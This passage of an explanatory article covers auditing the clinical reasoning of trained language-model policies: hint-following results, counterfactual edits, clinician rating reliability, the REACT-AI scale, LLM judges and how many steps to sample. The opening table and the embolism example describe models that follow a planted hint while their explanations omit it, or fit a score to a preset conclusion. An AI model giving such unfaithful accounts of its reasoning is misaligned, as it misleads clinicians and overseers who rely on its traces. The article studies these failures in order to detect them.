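| Correct answers with the hint | 27 | 17 | 15 |
| Answers that matched the hint | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Explanations that mentioned the hint | Almost none | 51 | Almost none |

The hint changed most of the answers, so an explanation that doesn't mention it omits the main cause. Models trained to follow instructions may treat such a hint as an instruction, which makes the high rate of agreement with it less surprising, but their explanations should still mention it.

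A clinical version could add a referral note reading "probably muscular pain" to the record of a patient with a high Wells score. If the policy then omits the scan and the note doesn't appear in its trace, the trace isn't a reliable account of the decision. The policy might also lower the Wells score to fit, by rating muscular pain as more likely than an embolism.

For pathway rewards, useful changes are ones that should reverse the decision, such as lowering a patient's heart rate so that her Wells total falls from 4.5 to 3. If the policy writes the correct total of 3 but still orders the scan without a D-dimer, its answer didn't come from the calculation. A team can also test the step itself by editing the written total and letting the policy continue from there.

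### Getting useful judgements from clinicians

All these audits depend on someone who can recognise a wrong step, and clinicians often disagree. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026), four kidney specialists graded four models on nine published cases. Each case had nine tasks, from summarising the patient to planning for sudden deterioration. The specialists independently graded the outputs, which were in random order without the models' names, as incorrect, reasonable but suboptimal, or correct.

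Their agreement was poor. The study measured it with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is close to 1 when raters consistently separate better answers from worse ones. The ICC for the specialists' combined ratings was 0.36. If $r_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ raters, a standard formula gives the reliability of a single one:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k} = \frac{0.36}{4 - 3 \times 0.36} \approx 0.12.$$

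At that level, a team would need to average the grades of more than 20 specialists to reach an ICC of 0.75. The ICC may make the specialists' judgement look worse than it was, because it also falls when the answers are all of similar quality. Still, one specialist's grades on cases like these would be a poor basis for deciding whether training had worked.

The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses and planning treatment. We should be careful with the scores themselves, because the published averages of about 6 to 8 don't fit the paper's 0-to-2 scale.

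Better instructions are probably a cheaper remedy than more raters. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for REACT-AI, a scale with 13 items, such as building a list of possible diagnoses and recognising uncertainty. For each item, raters match the response to written descriptions of minimal, competent and proficient reasoning rather than relying on a general impression. The scale assesses the quality of the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning produced the answer.

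The study has no results yet, and the team expects them in winter 2027. Its first phase will compare 180 model responses to five urgent cases with those of medical students and five experienced clinicians. Several parts of the plan would suit an audit of a trained policy:

- Raters don't know whether a response came from a model, a student or a clinician.
- The three examiners had to reach an ICC above 0.85 on practice cases before they could score study responses.
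- Two examiners score each response independently. The third steps in if they differ by more than one point on any item, and the final score is the median.
- Different clinicians write the cases, set the standard, answer the cases and score the responses.
- An LLM judge may take over the scoring only if it agrees closely enough with the human examiners, and no model judges its own family.

Agha and colleagues require the LLM judge's scores to agree with the examiners' scores, not just correlate with them. A judge that scored every response one point too high could correlate perfectly with the examiners without ever matching their scores.

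In the plan, the clinicians who wrote the cases discarded two of the original seven because they couldn't agree unanimously on the ideal answer. This makes scoring cleaner, but it removes the cases in which several paths may be valid. An audit of pathway rewards should keep some of these cases and let raters accept more than one path.

If training has changed a model's style, that style may affect its scores even when its name is hidden. To address this, Jiang and colleagues rewrote the untrained model's steps as flowing prose and the trained model's steps as a numbered outline, then had the judge score them again. The trained model still had far more errors. Clinicians could read both models' steps rewritten in one style, as long as someone checks that the rewriting hasn't changed the content.

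It also helps to hide the correct answer from raters at first. A rater who knows the diagnosis may mark down a reasonable suggestion just because it turned out to be wrong. When the judge in that study was given the answer, it marked 61.8% of the model's diagnostic suggestions as wrong after training, compared with 31.1% before. Without the answer, it marked 43.3% as wrong after training and 33.2% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

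Clinicians are also better suited to this work than lay readers. In a separate test by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians and ten lay readers rated the three models' answers to 30 patient questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the lay readers rated all three about equally well.

Unlike the physician study of MedGuideX, the comparison should be between the same policy before and after training, on cases that include wrong answers.

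### How many steps to check

A clean sample can be less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a clinician checks 60 independently sampled steps and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

So an error rate of nearly 5% is still plausible. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of $n$ steps contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 steps without an error.

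Even 5% would matter to a reader. If errors were independent, about 26% of six-step traces would contain at least one.

The sampled steps also have to be independent. Sixty steps from ten traces give less information than sixty steps from sixty traces, because a misread heart rate can spoil every later step in its trace. It is better to take one step from each trace and show the clinician the whole case and the earlier steps. A team should also sample extra steps with the error types that its scorer catches least often, and report those results separately.

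Checking a sample of steps will still miss omissions, because a safety check that the policy never wrote can't appear in the sample. To find omissions, a clinician has to compare some complete traces with the reference path and mark what is missing. If several traces about possible pulmonary embolism include an order for CTPA but no mention of kidney function, the reward needs fixing even if every sampled step was true.
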